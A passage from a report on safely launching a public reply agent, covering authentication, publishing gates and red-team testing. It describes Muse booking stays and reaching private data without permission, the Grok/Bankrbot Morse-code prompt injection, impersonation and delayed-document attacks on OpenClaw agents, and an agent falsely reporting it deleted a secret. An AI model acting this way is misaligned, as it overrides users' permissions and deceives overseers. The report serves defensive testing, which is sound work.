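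Meta employees have complained about Muse's behaviour. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen of their internal posts, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. One employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts he had never connected. Others received messages about childcare requests they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered. One reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it had mistakenly enrolled his dog in insurance costing $888 a month instead of $200, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026).

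Meta called these isolated incidents. Its spokesperson said that the model had hallucinated, or made up, many of the messages that seemed to come from other people's accounts, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances were real. According to UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats*, Meta also told Ars Technica that employees use different versions of Muse from the public. Customers may therefore not see the same faults at the same rate.

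Infobae reports that a member of the team behind Muse told colleagues that instructions pushing it to write to users between sessions seemed to be making it invent things to write about. Operators of posting agents could easily cause the same problem by telling an agent to keep an account active even on days with no news.

Most of these complaints don't show that Sentinel failed, because a strange message to Muse's own user is not an action on an outside service. The Airbnb booking is more troubling, since Meta had said that Muse checks with the user before a purchase. But the claim rests on one employee's account, and Reuters doesn't explain how the booking went through. Firmer evidence comes from outside security researchers at NebuSec, who found a way past Sentinel's restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*. Meta fixed the flaws before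 the researchers published, and nobody has reported a real attack that used them. Sheasha's statement that the agent can't override Sentinel is best read as a design goal.

### A gate that refuses by default

A gate also needs a rule for when it can't determine whether the conditions hold. Checks can stop working when the system around them changes. About four months before Muse's launch, a researcher found that one of its authentication checks trusted requests marked as internal. After Meta migrated part of the system, outside requests could carry the same marker. Meta fixed the flaw during internal testing and paid the researcher $300,000, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*.

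The pseudocode below publishes a message only if the switch is on and every required check has a valid, current record. Otherwise, it rejects the message.

```
REQUIRED = [account_check, sender_check, security_test, content_check]

function may_publish(message):
    try:
        if read_switch(message.account, message.kind) is not exactly "on":
            return REFUSE
        for check in REQUIRED:
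            record = read_record(check, message)
            if record is missing:                       return REFUSE
            if record.result is not exactly "pass":     return REFUSE
            if record.expiry is missing or has passed:  return REFUSE
            if record.covers does not match message:    return REFUSE
        return ALLOW
    on any error or timeout:
        return REFUSE

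function publish(message):    # only this process holds the write credential
    if may_publish(message) is exactly ALLOW:
        send(message)
    else:
        save_as_draft(message)
```

The gate has to work out `message.kind` from the request itself, because a hijacked model could label a reply as an original post. Requiring the exact value "on" keeps public replies off if someone misspells the setting, for example as "flase".

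The `covers` line ties each record to what was checked. The content check covers the final text and its recipient, so changing even one word after approval requires a new check. The security test covers a specific version of the agent, including its model and tools, so an update cancels the old result. The sender check covers who may trigger the agent. The records must be stored where the agent can't write to them, or a hijacked agent could mark its own checks as passed.

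`publish` should run immediately before sending. The dry-run check in the elizaOS sample runs earlier, before the message joins a queue. If `publish` ran there too, several replies already in the queue could still appear after an operator turned replies off.

Refusing by default can delay answers to passengers. The transport company receives about 21 questions an hour, so if the store of records fails for an hour, about 21 passengers wait for staff to deal with the saved drafts, and some may miss a train. A gate that allowed messages during errors would let the agent answer those passengers promptly, but without any checks, and anyone who could crash the gate could disable it.

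### When a logged-in browser can still post

These controls fail if the agent has another route to the account, such as the logged-in browser that might let Grok Bot post on X. After an employee logs in, the browser keeps a session cookie, a piece of data that lets the website recognise it as logged in. A read-only credential for X's official programming interface does not limit that session, and a gate in front of the plugin does not check what the agent types into the website.

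Muse has already behaved in a comparable way when reading messages. Reuters worked with staff from the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, to test whether Muse could read Signal chats. Muse relied on permissions from its initial setup rather than Meta's official tool for connecting apps. It read notifications on an Android phone and used accessibility and screenshot functions on an Apple laptop. Meta's spokesperson said Muse reaches other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant, but one Meta employee had found that Muse had access to Android notifications by default.

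The same request failed on an iPhone. A change Apple made to macOS that week largely closed the route on laptops. In both cases the operating system could impose a limit that Muse's list of connected apps did not.

Muse can use stored credentials without seeing them, including passwords the user types into its browser. This makes the passwords harder to steal, but a hijacked agent doesn't need the password to post if the browser is already logged in.

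Reply bots can also have a second route. The sample code in the elizaOS developer guide sets up a scraper, a program that collects data from web pages, alongside the official interface. The guide doesn't explain whether the scraper can post. The `plugin-x` page mentions that operators can also log in with cookies. An operator who does so can't rely on a read-only credential for the official interface to block replies.

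To keep the account's login off the agent's computer, the operator ends all existing sessions, has the agent read posts through the official interface, and blocks the platform's website on the agent's network. If the agent must use the website, the outgoing check must distinguish requests that load a page from requests that publish a post. The browser encrypts both, so the check must decrypt the traffic, and a change to the website could break the check's rules. Other connected services need the same attention. A scheduling tool, for example, often holds its own write credential for the company's account.

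Before relying on the switch, the operator should turn it off and try to publish a harmless message through every route, including the browser, the command line and any scheduling tool. A person or a simple script should make these attempts from the agent's computer, using the logins the agent can use. Asking the agent to post is not enough, because it may decline only because it was instructed to, while the route is still open.

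## Authentication: whose account, whose instructions, whose words

A developer who promises to keep public replies off "until authentication passes" could mean any of four things: that the agent has permission to use the account, that the person instructing it has the right to do so, that the agent wrote a given post rather than someone with authorized or stolen access, or that a known person has agreed to answer for what it publishes. The transport company could meet any one of these conditions and fail the other three.

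*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorisation, which determines what that person or program may do. X can tell the company which account sent a message, but not whether that account may give the agent instructions.

### Permission to use the account

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it the account's password. This has become common, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, and it makes the agent's actions hard to distinguish from the employee's. It also lets the agent do everything the employee can do, including changing the password.

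OAuth, a widely used standard for connecting apps to accounts, avoids this by giving the agent its own limited credential. X's *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Code Flow with PKCE* sets out X's version. For the transport company, it would work as follows:

1. The company registers the agent as an app with X and turns on OAuth 2.0 in the app's settings.
2. The agent's software sends an employee to a page on X, along with a list of the permissions it wants. For a dry run, the list needs only reading permissions such as `tweet.read`. Publishing requires `tweet.write`.
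3. The employee, signed in to the company's account, sees the request and accepts or refuses it. This happens on X's own site, so the agent never sees the password.
4. X sends the employee's browser back to the agent's software with a temporary code.
5. The software exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to every later request.

PKCE ("proof key for code exchange") protects the temporary code. The software generates a secret at the start and sends X a scrambled version, then sends the original when it exchanges the code. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.

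The consent dialog suits a staged release because the company can request reading permissions for the dry run and send the employee back to grant `tweet.write` once the tests have passed. But the dialog proves only that someone who was signed in to the company's account agreed. If five people share the login, an intern could connect an agent without asking anyone, so the company needs its own record of who approved the connection.

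The access token lasts two hours by default, according to X's OAuth documentation. A reply bot that runs overnight needs access for longer, so its developer also requests a permission called `offline.access`. X then issues a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without involving the employee. Someone who steals only the access token can use it for at most two hours, in which the agent would normally answer about 42 questions. The refresh token may let a thief keep posting until the company revokes it, so the two-hour limit offers little protection if the company stores both tokens in the same file.

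Under OAuth 1.0a, an older version of the standard, tokens work until someone revokes them. X lets an app revoke a token using the app's own credentials. The company should also know how to disconnect the app in the account's settings, because a hijacked agent may not revoke its own access. Revoking a token stops new posts but doesn't remove published ones.

Tokens like these are usually bearer tokens, which the platform accepts from whoever presents them. NIST points out that they therefore don't prove identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a cryptographic key so that a stolen token is useless without the key, but the platform has to support it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens.

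### Permission to instruct the agent

OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, has unusually detailed rules about who may talk to it. Its *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for private messages. Under "pairing", the default, an unknown sender receives a code, and the agent ignores them until the operator approves the code. Under "allowlist", the agent blocks unknown senders without offering a code. Under "open", anyone can write to the agent, but only if the operator adds an asterisk to the list of permitted senders. Under "disabled", the agent ignores all private messages.

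Pairing codes expire after an hour, and each channel can have only three pending requests. These limits stop a stranger from piling up hundreds of requests in the hope that a tired operator approves one. However, three strangers could fill the queue and keep out a real employee for up to an hour. Approval links the agent to a messaging account but doesn't establish who is holding the phone, so the operator should confirm the code with the employee another way, such as by calling them.

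In group chats, OpenClaw first checks whether the group and the sender are on the relevant allowlists, then whether the message mentions the agent or replies to it. An unlisted sender therefore can't get through by replying to the agent. A mention rule alone helps prevent accidental triggers, but it doesn't restrict who can trigger the agent, since anyone can type its name.

A public reply bot can't answer only a list of trusted people, because its job is to answer strangers. The transport company has to let hundreds of passengers trigger an answer each day without letting any of them change the refund rules, turn off a check or order an announcement.

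In OpenClaw, the operator can set a separate list of people who may use commands. Without one, the channel's ordinary list determines who may use them, and if that list is empty or contains an asterisk, anyone in the channel can. An operator who opens a channel to the public may therefore unintentionally open its commands too.

OpenClaw also puts all private messages into one shared session by default, which suits a single owner who writes from several devices. If passengers shared that session, one passenger's booking reference could appear in an answer to another. OpenClaw recommends a separate session for each sender when several people can write to the agent.

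OpenClaw also distinguishes between who can trigger the agent and whose text the model can read. Suppose an employee on the list mentions the agent under a stranger's complaint and asks it to respond. The employee is authorised to trigger the agent, but the model also receives the complaint and any instructions hidden in it. OpenClaw passes on all such context by default. A stricter setting removes text from unlisted senders, but in this case it would remove the complaint the agent is supposed to answer.

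If a stranger's text is merely visible to the agent, OpenClaw doesn't count that as an authentication bypass. That seems right, since the check did what it was designed to do. So an operator who has passed this check still needs to test whether a stranger's text can take control of the agent.

### Proof that the agent wrote the post

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in late January 2026, showed how little an account's name can reveal about who is posting. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a database key in the website's public code. Such a key can be harmless if the database restricts what each visitor may see, but Moltbook's database had no such restrictions.

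Wiz could read 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained keys to OpenAI's services. An outsider with an agent's token could have posted and sent messages as that agent, and the database held a token for every agent on the site.

Moltbook's maintainer first blocked access to the most sensitive records, but Wiz could still change public ones and edited a live post to prove it. An outsider could therefore have changed what an agent appeared to say without using its token. The maintainer finished the repairs just over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same flaw.

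Securing Moltbook's database would not have solved its authorship problem, because the site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI system. A person could post as one with a simple web request. The database listed about 17,000 human owners, with an average of 88 agents each. But Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Gal Nagli of Wiz had his own AI agent register a million accounts. If that average includes his accounts, the other owners had about 30 agents each.

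Posts about overthrowing humans alarmed some readers. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, told Huamani that the site probably mixed posts written by people, posts written by AI, and posts written by AI on themes that people had chosen. The transport company's account could easily contain the same mixture. For example, an employee might tell the agent to blame a contractor for a delay, then change two words of the draft.

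The company needs to keep track of who wrote and published each post. If the account accuses a driver of being drunk, the company can't fix the cause until it knows whether the agent, an employee or someone who broke into the account posted the accusation. If staff rewrite the agent's worst answers during the approval stage, the published replies will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

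One experiment tried to prove that no human could be writing an account's posts. In October 2024, developers from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research group, ran an X account called @tee_hee_he from a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The program inside it took over the passwords to the X account and its email address, so the developers no longer knew them. The hardware could then produce a signed statement, called a remote attestation, showing which program was running. Anyone who trusted the hardware and inspected the program could conclude that the developers had locked themselves out. They designed the program to release the passwords after a set period.

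A proof like this has several limits. X controls its own service and could still reset the account. An old login session or app token might still work, so the proof must cover those too. If the model runs on another company's servers, the attestation may cover only the program that calls it. Strangers can still influence what the agent writes, because it reads their replies.

Exclusive control would also be bad for the transport company, because its staff must be able to delete a false accusation. A simpler approach is to give the agent its own token and have the publishing process record every post, with the agent's version and any human edits. The company can then compare this log with the account's public timeline to find any posts that were published some other way.

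### Who answers for the agent

A valid token shows that the company's account let an app post, but not who set up the agent, which version is running or what limits it has. A platform's bot label gives readers even less information. South and colleagues propose adding this information to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in, so that a website can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action.

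Their framework uses three tokens. The user's ID token is the same one used in ordinary logins. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations. A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets what the agent may do and for how long. The transport company's delegation token might record that the head of customer service allowed version 3 of the agent to answer questions about delays and fares until 30 June. The scheme helps only if the platform checks the tokens.

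South and colleagues conclude that plain language is convenient for writing an agent's limits but too ambiguous to rely on alone. They recommend structured rules that specify which resources the agent may use and that ordinary software can enforce. A model can translate a plain instruction into such a rule for a person to review. This works for "do not open the staff directory", because software can block access to the directory. It works much less well for "do not accuse anyone", because the agent can make an accusation using only the passenger's own message.

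NIST is working on the same problem, mostly for agents inside organisations. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie that action to a human's approval. They left public-facing agents to possible later work. Their paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update, and NIST's ten principles followed in October. These cover consumer as well as enterprise uses. They give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access and a log that the agent can't alter. The project was still collecting comments in November, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI.)

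Meta (2026) already uses part of this approach on its internal systems. Its agents make requests with signed tokens that name both the agent and the person it is acting for. Meta warns that an agent's identity can get lost when another system acts on its behalf, in which case rules written for agents no longer apply. The transport company could have this problem if its agent queues replies in a scheduling tool, because X would receive the request from the tool rather than from the agent.

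Payment systems go further and tie each authorisation to the content of the transaction. *Provable Authority* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this with signed mandates, and that later work makes each authorisation usable only once. A publishing gate that ties each approval to the exact text and recipient does much the same for replies. Single-use approvals would also stop the agent from posting an approved reply more than once.

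### When one bot's reply became another bot's order

In the Grok and Bankrbot case, money went to a stranger even though every account involved was genuine. Bankrbot creates cryptocurrency tokens and sends payments when X users ask it to in plain language. Its developer, Bankr, automatically provides a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok, xAI's chatbot that answers questions publicly on X, had one of these wallets.

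The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) traces the incident to March 2025, when a user asked Grok to suggest a name for a token. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot (DRB), and Bankrbot created the token. Users then got Grok to launch 16 more. In a 7 March post quoted by BlockTempo, Bankr's founder wrote that someone had tricked Grok into sending away fees it had earned from its tokens. Bankr stopped its bot from responding to Grok, and the founder told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

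Bankr later rewrote its agent and left out the block. On 4 May 2026, an attacker took advantage of this, as CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs from posts on X:

1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token that expanded what it could transfer. The attacker had sent it as a gift, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, although CryptoSlate says only that the attacker had identified it there beforehand.
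2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok translated it in a public reply. The plain English text tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send tokens.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent three billion DRB to the attacker.

The attacker's message has disappeared, so its exact wording is uncertain. BeInCrypto valued the lost tokens at about $174,000 at the time, while OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's founder said 80% of the money had come back. A group representing DRB holders called the episode theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. The remaining 20% was still in dispute.

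Grok wrote the reply from its own account, which it had permission to use, and nobody stole a password or a key. Bankrbot identified the account correctly but wrongly treated anything the account published as an instruction from someone entitled to spend the money. The text came from a stranger, and Grok had only translated it. Responsibility was also unclear, since nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

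Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it. According to Biometric Update, NIST says preventing such attacks takes several controls together, including clear delegation, minimal permissions and access decisions that follow fixed rules. Bankr had relied on a single block aimed at one account, and lost it in a rewrite. Sending Bankrbot a harmless test order from Grok's account before each release would have revealed that the block was missing.

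Bankr has restored the block and added a setting that lets account owners disable actions triggered by replies on X. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* also lists a default limit of $500 per transaction. The May transfer was at least 300 times that amount, so the limit would have stopped it regardless of how the attacker persuaded Grok. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) makes the same argument for checking each payment against a cap or a list of approved recipients that the operator registered in advance.

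The transport company's agent could also trigger other software, even without a wallet. Suppose the refund department runs a program that monitors the company's account and pays out whenever it finds "refund approved" next to a booking reference. A passenger could ask the agent to repeat that phrase, and a check for insults or false claims about staff might not flag it. The refund program should accept instructions only through a private channel that verifies the sender. As an extra precaution, the company could stop its agent from tagging accounts that aren't part of the conversation.

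### What the company should require

For each of the four conditions, the company can set a requirement that someone is able to test.

| Question | Condition for passing | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| May this agent use this account? | An employee with the authority to do so approved the connection, the token has only the permissions this stage needs, and a trial revocation stopped the agent from posting | The agent uses a valid token to publish a wrong departure time |
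| May this person instruct it? | Only listed staff can give commands, a command from an unlisted account failed in a test, and no other system treats the agent's posts as orders | A passenger who may only ask questions asks a misleading one |
| Did the agent write this post? | Every post on the account matches a log entry that shows the agent's version and any human edits | The log accurately records a defamatory reply |
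| Who answers for it? | A named employee has accepted responsibility, the agent's limits and their expiry date are on record, and someone is on call whenever the agent posts | The employee learns of the reply after thousands of people have read it |

An agent can meet all four conditions and still make a serious mistake, such as repeating a passenger's unproven claim that a driver was drunk. In that example, the token is valid, and the passenger only asked for a response. The log shows that the agent wrote the reply, and the head of customer service has accepted responsibility for it.

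*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* recounts how an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. The stranger had openly asked for about $320. Reports described the transfer as an error, and checking the stranger's identity would not have corrected the amount.

These conditions are still worth enforcing, because they reduce the number of people who can misuse the account and make it easier to trace what went wrong. But they don't measure the quality of the answers. If the company replaced its model with one that invented half its answers, and updated the version number in its records, the agent would still pass all four checks.

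## Testing whether strangers can take control of the agent

A passenger who is not authorized to command the transport agent can still write a command in a public post, and the model might obey it. Authentication does not prevent this, because the agent has to read passengers' posts to answer them. The company therefore has to test separately whether a stranger's text can change what the agent does.

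### From a public mention to an instruction

When a passenger mentions the account, the agent's software combines the company's standing instructions and the context for the reply into one text. The context includes the thread and the service data, and may also include a quoted post, a linked page or an image. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the company's instructions priority. But the model learns this priority from examples and does not always apply it, so an order in a passenger's post can have the same effect as one from the company.

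Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models). A hijacked reply agent could announce that the airport line has closed, publish another passenger's booking reference, or post text that makes another program transfer funds, as Grok did with Bankrbot. If it has write permission on X, it could also delete the company's genuine notices.

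One attack can reach many agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes and can compromise every agent that summarises it. A public post is even easier to distribute, since any reply bot that reads the thread will also read the attack.

An employee checking a thread on screen may not notice the planted text. Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts* describes a Moltbook post in which human readers saw only a cheerful greeting. The post's code contained a hidden instruction for any agent reading it to upvote the post.

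Zenity Labs, a security research group, tested this on agents that other people were running. It published posts on Moltbook with links to a server it controlled, then mapped the internet addresses from which agents opened them. A public post from a stranger was enough to make some agents act. The map can't reliably show how many agents are vulnerable, because the requests were harmless and several agents may share one address. An agent that opens an attacker's link also lets the attacker send it more text, without a platform's length limit.

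Many attacks contain no disguised command. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) covers nine days of Moltbook activity, with 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from about 27,000 agents. Social engineering (manipulating a target through lies or pressure) made up 31.9% of the attacks it found, and prompt injection only 3.7%. Adversarial posts drew six times as much engagement as normal ones, although an agent that comments on an attack has not necessarily fallen for it. The mix may differ on X, where most users are people, but a security test that used only disguised commands would miss the most common kind of attack on Moltbook.

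### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta proposes its rule as a precaution until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes things or communicates with the outside world.

The worst attacks require an agent that reads untrusted input, has access to private data, and can send messages without a person's approval. In Meta's example, a spam email contains instructions for an email agent to collect the private contents of its user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if the agent reads only email from trusted senders, if it has no private data to send, or if a person checks each draft before it goes to an unfamiliar recipient.

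Meta says an agent should not operate autonomously if its task needs all three properties and it can't start a new session partway through. It then needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable way of validating its actions. Starting a new session helps because the model begins with an empty context, without the stranger's text.

The transport agent has property A because it reads strangers' posts, and property C because it publishes answers. It should therefore have no access to private data unless someone supervises its actions. It can answer questions about delays, fares and lost property from information the company already publishes. When a passenger asks about a particular refund, the agent can look up the booking and draft an answer, but an employee must approve it before it goes out. If only 50 of the 500 daily questions need approval, staff can keep up.

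An agent that writes service notices from the company's internal data has properties B and C (access to that data and the power to post), so it should not read mentions at all. The company would do better to run two agents than to give one agent both of these properties and access to the public's messages.

Meta also allows an agent to change its arrangement during a session, as long as the change breaks the chain of attack. The transport agent could read a complaint while it can still post, then lose that ability for the rest of the session before it opens the booking record. Software outside the model would have to enforce the switch, since an attacker may already control the model by then.

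Private data can also reach the agent by accident, through a session that several passengers share or through stored details from earlier conversations. The company's instructions to the model may contain private details too, such as a manager's phone number for emergencies.

The rule may not permit unsupervised public replies at all. Meta does not define a sensitive system, and a company's official account could easily count as one. Meta's example of an agent with properties A and C is a research assistant whose browser starts without any saved logins, whereas a reply agent must post through the company's account. If that account counts as a sensitive system, every official reply bot has all three properties and always needs supervision. A looser reading, which counts only the data behind the account, is closer to Meta's concern with stolen data, but it understates the damage someone can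 do with the account alone.

Meta says the rule does not protect against spam, the agent's own mistakes or hallucinations, or less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. For an assistant with one user, a false answer may well be less serious than stolen emails. But a posting agent publishes its answers, and a false announcement about the last train could strand hundreds of people. Meta adds that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

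### What happened when researchers attacked working agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents running on OpenClaw. The agents had memory, email accounts and access to Discord, a group chat service. They could run commands on their own isolated machines and edit their own instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. They wrote up eleven cases in which attacks worked or agents otherwise behaved unexpectedly, and five in which the agents resisted the attacks.

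In one case, the researchers planted a made-up owner's personal details in an agent's mailbox. The agent refused when a stranger asked directly for a social security number contained in one of the emails. But when asked to forward the whole email, it sent everything, including that number, a bank account number and medical details. If testers had only asked for the number directly, the agent would have passed.

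In another attack, a researcher changed his Discord display name to that of the agent's owner. The agent noticed because his user ID had not changed. But when he opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt, it accepted him as the owner. It deleted its memory and instruction files at his request and gave him administrative access.

A third attack worked after a delay. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a set of rules for its chat server and to save a link to the document in its memory. He could still edit the document and later added his own rules. When he reminded the agent to check them, it removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked. The document was harmless when the agent first read it, so a test that ended that day would have found no problem.

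The case closest to a public reply happened after the two weeks ended. A researcher posing as the owner reported an invented emergency and accused a named person of making a serious threat. The agent emailed the accusation to all its contacts, and recipients began asking about it within minutes. It also tried to post on Moltbook but couldn't, because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. If the transport agent did the same to a driver, it would be a serious failure.

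These four cases involved only two agents, both running on Kimi K2.5, so another model might have resisted. But the two Claude agents also carried out most commands from outsiders, as long as they did not look harmful.

The agents resisted some attacks that sound more sophisticated. One agent refused instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, as well as messages disguised as system settings or administrator commands. It refused more than 14 variations of the last approach. But Shapira and colleagues warn against taking much reassurance from failed attacks, since several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them succeeded.

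Shapira and colleagues could show that a weakness exists but not how common it is, because they looked for single examples and did not record every failed attempt. Their agents were also unusually exposed. In a later version of the paper, the researchers acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which untrusted people should have no direct access to an agent's channels. Many of these attacks would not have worked on a reply agent with no command line or mailbox. But such an agent can't follow OpenClaw's recommendation either, because it has to reply to people nobody has vetted.

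### One attempt and many

The figures in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models and replayed them in 37 scenarios involving coding, software tools and computers with a graphical interface. It then calculated how likely an attacker was to succeed within a given number of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures for a model working through a graphical interface, taken from an Anthropic system card published in February 2026.

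| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Success with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 |
| Claude Fable 5, Gray Swan | 0.6% | 6.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from a different test, so they can't be used to measure how much Anthropic's models improved during the year, but they varied widely by setting. Even with safeguards, a set of 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time on the graphical interface, according to VentureBeat, while all 200 failed in a constrained coding environment. Fable 5.1 was also weakest on graphical interfaces, where a set of 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. This is another reason to give a posting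 agent a limited connection to the platform rather than a browser.

The success rate of one attempt also doesn't reliably predict the risk from many. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded about 86% of the time (1 − 0.822¹⁰). The measured success rate was lower than that even with 200 attempts. Attacks apparently almost always fail on some tasks but succeed quickly on others, and only repeated attempts on each task can show which tasks are vulnerable.

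Attackers' success rates vary widely by model. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. If these rates applied to the transport agent and 100 people each made 15 attempts, about one would succeed against Fable 5.1 and about nine against Gemini 3.7 Flash.

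These rates may understate how often attacks would succeed against a public reply agent. Someone baiting the transport agent can read each public answer and adjust the next attempt, but Gray Swan's attacks are a fixed set that nobody adapted to Fable 5.1 after seeing its responses. Anthropic notes that models do worse on the benchmark if they were targets in the competitions that produced the attacks, because people had tailored the attacks to them, so it reports only on models that were not targets.

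The benchmark also measures different harms, such as stolen data, destroyed files and unintended payments. A model could avoid causing any of these and still insult a driver because a stranger told it to. The transport company can use the published rates to choose a model, but they aren't evidence that its own agent is ready.

### A test before release

The company should test the complete agent, with the same model, instructions, tools and publishing gate it intends to release. The agent should post to a test account that only the testers can see, since a successful attack on the real account would do the damage the test is meant to prevent. Some testers should come from outside the team that built the agent, because the builders will tend to try attacks they have already thought of.

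Before the test, the company invents distinctive booking references, phone numbers and passwords. It plants some where the agent can read them, such as its instructions and memory, and others where it should have no access, such as the booking system and the staff directory. If a reply contains a reference from the booking system, the access controls have failed, while a phone number from the instructions means the model has revealed something it should not have been given. Software can search the replies and outgoing web requests for exact copies, but a person also needs to read them because the agent might translate or paraphrase a secret.

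**Hostile threads.** Testers should ask for secrets both directly and indirectly, claim to be managers, invent emergencies and keep up the pressure over many messages. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher blamed an agent for a real breach of privacy and rejected each remedy until it offered a larger one. The agent announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but answered again whenever someone addressed it. Testers should also try again from a new account or thread after each refusal, because that is how the false owner got in.

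The testers put instructions in places other than the question, such as an earlier post, a quoted post, a linked page or a picture. They also ask the agent to translate or repeat a stranger's words, because Grok's translation set off Bankrbot. If the agent saves anything between conversations, the testers should change a linked page after the agent has read it once, then return to the agent a few days later.

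When Shapira and colleagues told two agents to answer each other's messages, the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes. A reply agent could get into a similar loop in public with another company's bot. The test should include a bot that answers every reply, and the software should end the exchange after a set number of turns.

The testers should also send ordinary questions throughout. Without them, an agent that refuses to answer anybody would get a perfect score.

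For each attack, the company should record whether the model followed the stranger's instruction in its draft and whether the draft got past the gate. If the gate catches all ten of an agent's bad drafts, the agent has published nothing harmful, but its safety depends on the gate continuing to work. The company should take both results from the logs and the test account, never from the agent's own report. One agent told Shapira and colleagues that it had deleted a secret, but the email containing the secret was still in the mailbox.

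The number of attempts matters as much as the pass mark. The transport company might choose 20 goals, such as making the agent announce a false closure or reveal a planted reference, and have testers make 15 attempts at each. That is 300 attempts, or 25 hours of work at five minutes each. An agent that gives way to one attack in 100 would resist all 15 attempts in a set of 15 independent attempts 86% of the time, but would resist all 300 only 5% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same goal are not fully independent, so the evidence from 300 attempts is somewhat weaker than this suggests.

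A reasonable pass mark would require that no attack produce any of the most serious outcomes: leaking a planted secret, publishing an accusation or false announcement that the attacker chose, deleting a post, or triggering an action in another system. The company could tolerate a few lesser lapses, such as a stranger getting the agent to write a rhyme about buses. It should set these limits before the test begins, when nobody knows whether they will delay the launch.

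After a failure, the company should fix the cause and run the test again with new attacks. If it reuses the old ones, a pass may show only that the agent now recognises those messages. The company should also test the agent again after each update, and updates may come often. Anthropic published its results for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and by 11 November Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was reviewing the system card for its successor.

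## Testing what the agent would say in public

An agent that resists every attack can still send a passenger to the wrong platform, repeat an unproven accusation or promise a refund that the company doesn't owe. The company has to read the agent's replies to ordinary messages, including unwelcome ones, to learn how often it would make such mistakes.

### The matplotlib case

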